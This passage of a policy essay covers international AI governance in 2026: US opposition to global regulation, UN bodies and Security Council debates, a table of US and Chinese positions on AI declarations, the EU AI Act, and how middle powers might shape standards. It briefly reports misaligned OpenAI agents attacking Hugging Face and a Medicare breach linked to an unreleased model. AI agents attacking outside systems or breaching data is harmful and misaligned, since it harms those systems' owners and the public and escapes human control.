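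One test of how much the new organisation has to do with safety would be whether China lets the other members examine a Chinese model before its release.

### What Washington rejects

On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

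Washington accepts some international work on AI safety but objects to a body with authority over American companies. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should build their own expertise and share good practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He pointed to the US government's work with American laboratories on testing and to clearing houses that coordinate fixes for software flaws. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, and he advised other countries to do the same for their own people.

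There is a reasonable case for national over international regulation, because voters can remove a legislator who regulates badly but can't remove an international regulator, which would also answer partly to authoritarian governments. But the US Congress has passed no general AI law, and Australian legislation can't control a training run in California.

The American position also has a commercial side. In early 2026 Kratsios told a session in India on American AI exports that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. A few months later, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic took two of the best American models away from customers everywhere. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad that American officials recognised the danger of such models but called the move "strictly nationalist",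 as Capacity's *ai bosses caution g7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports. Any country that followed Kratsios's advice and relied on American AI now has to allow for another such order.

On the day of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, Roytburg reported. But the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. That position is probably sincere, up to a point. A UN framework would give China a strong voice, and nobody has yet asked it to accept a particular inspection.

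### Evidence and debate at the United Nations

The UN's most useful contribution so far may be an independent account of the facts about AI. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against and China voted in favour, though the panel includes experts from both countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, co-chairs it.

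In September the panel published a brief on misaligned AI agents that described in detail how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A government with no AI laboratory could read about the attack without relying wholly on OpenAI or the US government. But the panel can't demand a company's records, so it depends on what companies and their chosen investigators disclose.

The General Assembly created a second body in the same resolution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 member states can discuss AI. It held an opening session in New York in September 2025, and the resolution scheduled full meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Arms Control Association notes that the opening session covered AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military uses. Leaving out military uses makes it easier for rivals to attend, but it also keeps the risk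 of accidental war off the agenda.

The Security Council can discuss that risk. It first met on AI in 2023, when China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

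Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and later create a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Both companies sell closed models and could afford the tests such a system would require, but smaller competitors might not be able to.

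Pakistan's foreign minister wanted humans to keep control of AI but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many developing countries suspect that rules against dangerous AI will end up keeping them from having AI at all. Supporters of binding limits need to address this concern, perhaps with guaranteed access to safe models for countries that accept the limits.

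China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He said humans must always keep the final decision in military uses of AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He also denounced unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony", as translated in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Kratsios, of the United States, said dialogue must not "drift towards global governance".

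The UN Security Council can impose legal duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution. The UN therefore can't bind either country on AI without that country's consent.

### Who signs and who stays out

Two days before the Security Council met, 22 leaders issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The leaders of Finland, Norway, Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa were among them, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked developers to accept compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and call governments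 together when an AI system passes a defined level of ability.

The call isn't binding, and it leaves those levels undefined. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions. Kazakhstan signed the call two months after helping to found China's organisation, so the signatories don't divide neatly into American and Chinese camps.

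The table shows how the two powers have treated the main declarations and bodies outside the UN.

| Declaration or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Founding member | Not a member |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
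| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Not a founder | Founder |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories |
| Military AI: The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI: American political declaration, 2023 | Author | Did not sign |
| Military AI: Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
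| Military AI: A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. By the Paris summit, the meetings were largely about investment and access. The New Delhi declaration contained only voluntary commitments, which is partly why the United States and China could both sign it. The summits still bring together ministers from rival countries, but they have moved away from the subject that made them useful for safety.

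The record on military AI is more discouraging. The declaration at A Coruña, in Spain, set out principles for the responsible use of AI in war, including human responsibility for weapons. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. Trump and Xi reached their unwritten understanding on military decisions nine months later, so their absence in Spain didn't mean they rejected human control. They may simply prefer to settle such matters with each other. That could be reasonable for nuclear command, where two or three countries matter most, but it would leave out the many other countries that are buying armed drones.

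The network of safety institutes does the most practical work. Its founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ, because rules can't be based on results that depend on who runs the test. In December 2025 the members renamed the network to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. The change suited the Trump administration and may have helped keep the United States in the network.

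China's absence limits the network only partly, because members can download many Chinese models and test them without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. They do need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased American model. But without Chinese partners, members can't agree with Beijing on how to run a test, so Chinese officials have little reason to accept a bad result.

### Europe's market rules

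The European Union (EU) regulates AI mainly as a product. Its AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. For other systems, developers selling in the EU have the same duties wherever they come from, so unlike export controls, the rules don't single out a rival.

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide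 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules reach American companies, which earn a lot of money in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act. Developers rarely want to build a separate model for Europe, so safety tests done to comply with the Act can also protect people in the United States and China.

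The rules affect Chinese companies much less. No major Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories. Training DeepSeek's R1 took less than half the calculations needed to meet the EU's threshold, although the largest released Chinese models exceed it and the Commission can designate smaller ones. A fine based on turnover is less of a deterrent to a company that gives its models away and has few European customers or assets. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek's app to be blocked over privacy, but Italians could still download the model's weights and run it themselves.

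The Act may also fail to cover models that developers in either country keep for internal research, because its duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the European market. OpenAI, for example, never intended to release the model behind the Medicare breach.

### Can middle powers set the standard?

Supporters of the middle powers can point to a good precedent from nuclear arms control. In 1976 Sweden proposed that scientists from several countries work out how to detect underground nuclear tests. American and Soviet scientists took part, and over the next two decades the group exchanged earthquake data and ran trials. Much of the engineering was ready by the time a treaty became politically possible, and the group's work became the basis for the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

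Engineers haven't finished the tools for checking what chips are doing, but other countries could help by testing AI models. Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China, could run the same test on an American and a Chinese model and give both governments the results. In 2025 it brought together researchers from both countries, who agreed on priorities for safety research. Using a neutral laboratory would ease each country's fear that the other's inspectors were there to learn its secrets, though spies from both countries would target the laboratory.

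Middle powers can make an agreement easier to verify, but they cannot make the United States or China want one. Both countries signed the nuclear test-ban treaty, but neither has ratified it, which is one reason it has never come into force.

Other countries also depend on the countries they hope to influence. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies may fall behind economically and militarily if they don't adopt foreign frontier models, but the state that controls those models can withhold them. The memo proposes that these economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models together.

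That might give them a say in the rules, but it could also increase the danger. In the example of countries A and B, basic testing leaves each country's laboratory with a 4% chance of a serious accident, so there is about an 8% chance of at least one. A third laboratory with the same precautions would raise that to about 12%. The extra risk might be worth taking if the new laboratory tested more thoroughly than the others and gave its members enough influence to improve the rules. But a project founded to catch up would be under pressure to hurry.

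In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compares computing power to the essential supplies that a country secures in case of a crisis, and says that this has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. A government that can keep its hospitals and banks running when Washington or Beijing cuts off a model can criticise either of them without putting those services at risk. Keeping the services running requires far less computing power than building a frontier model, and it adds no new competitor to the race.

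Some smaller countries have more leverage than they use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need. Their governments could in theory allow sales only to buyers who accept safety rules. But the Netherlands has used its position to support American restrictions on China, and it relies on the United States for its defence, so it is unlikely to impose conditions on American companies.

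The middle powers' best chance is probably to write something that the United States and China would each find useful anyway. Washington and Beijing still haven't defined an AI incident. If Australia, Britain and Singapore agreed on a definition and a standard reporting form, and used them for a year, the two governments could adopt both without conceding anything to each other. Britain will chair the G20, which includes both countries, in 2027. It wants members to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kratsios would probably call that global governance, but he would find it harder to object to a shared reporting form.
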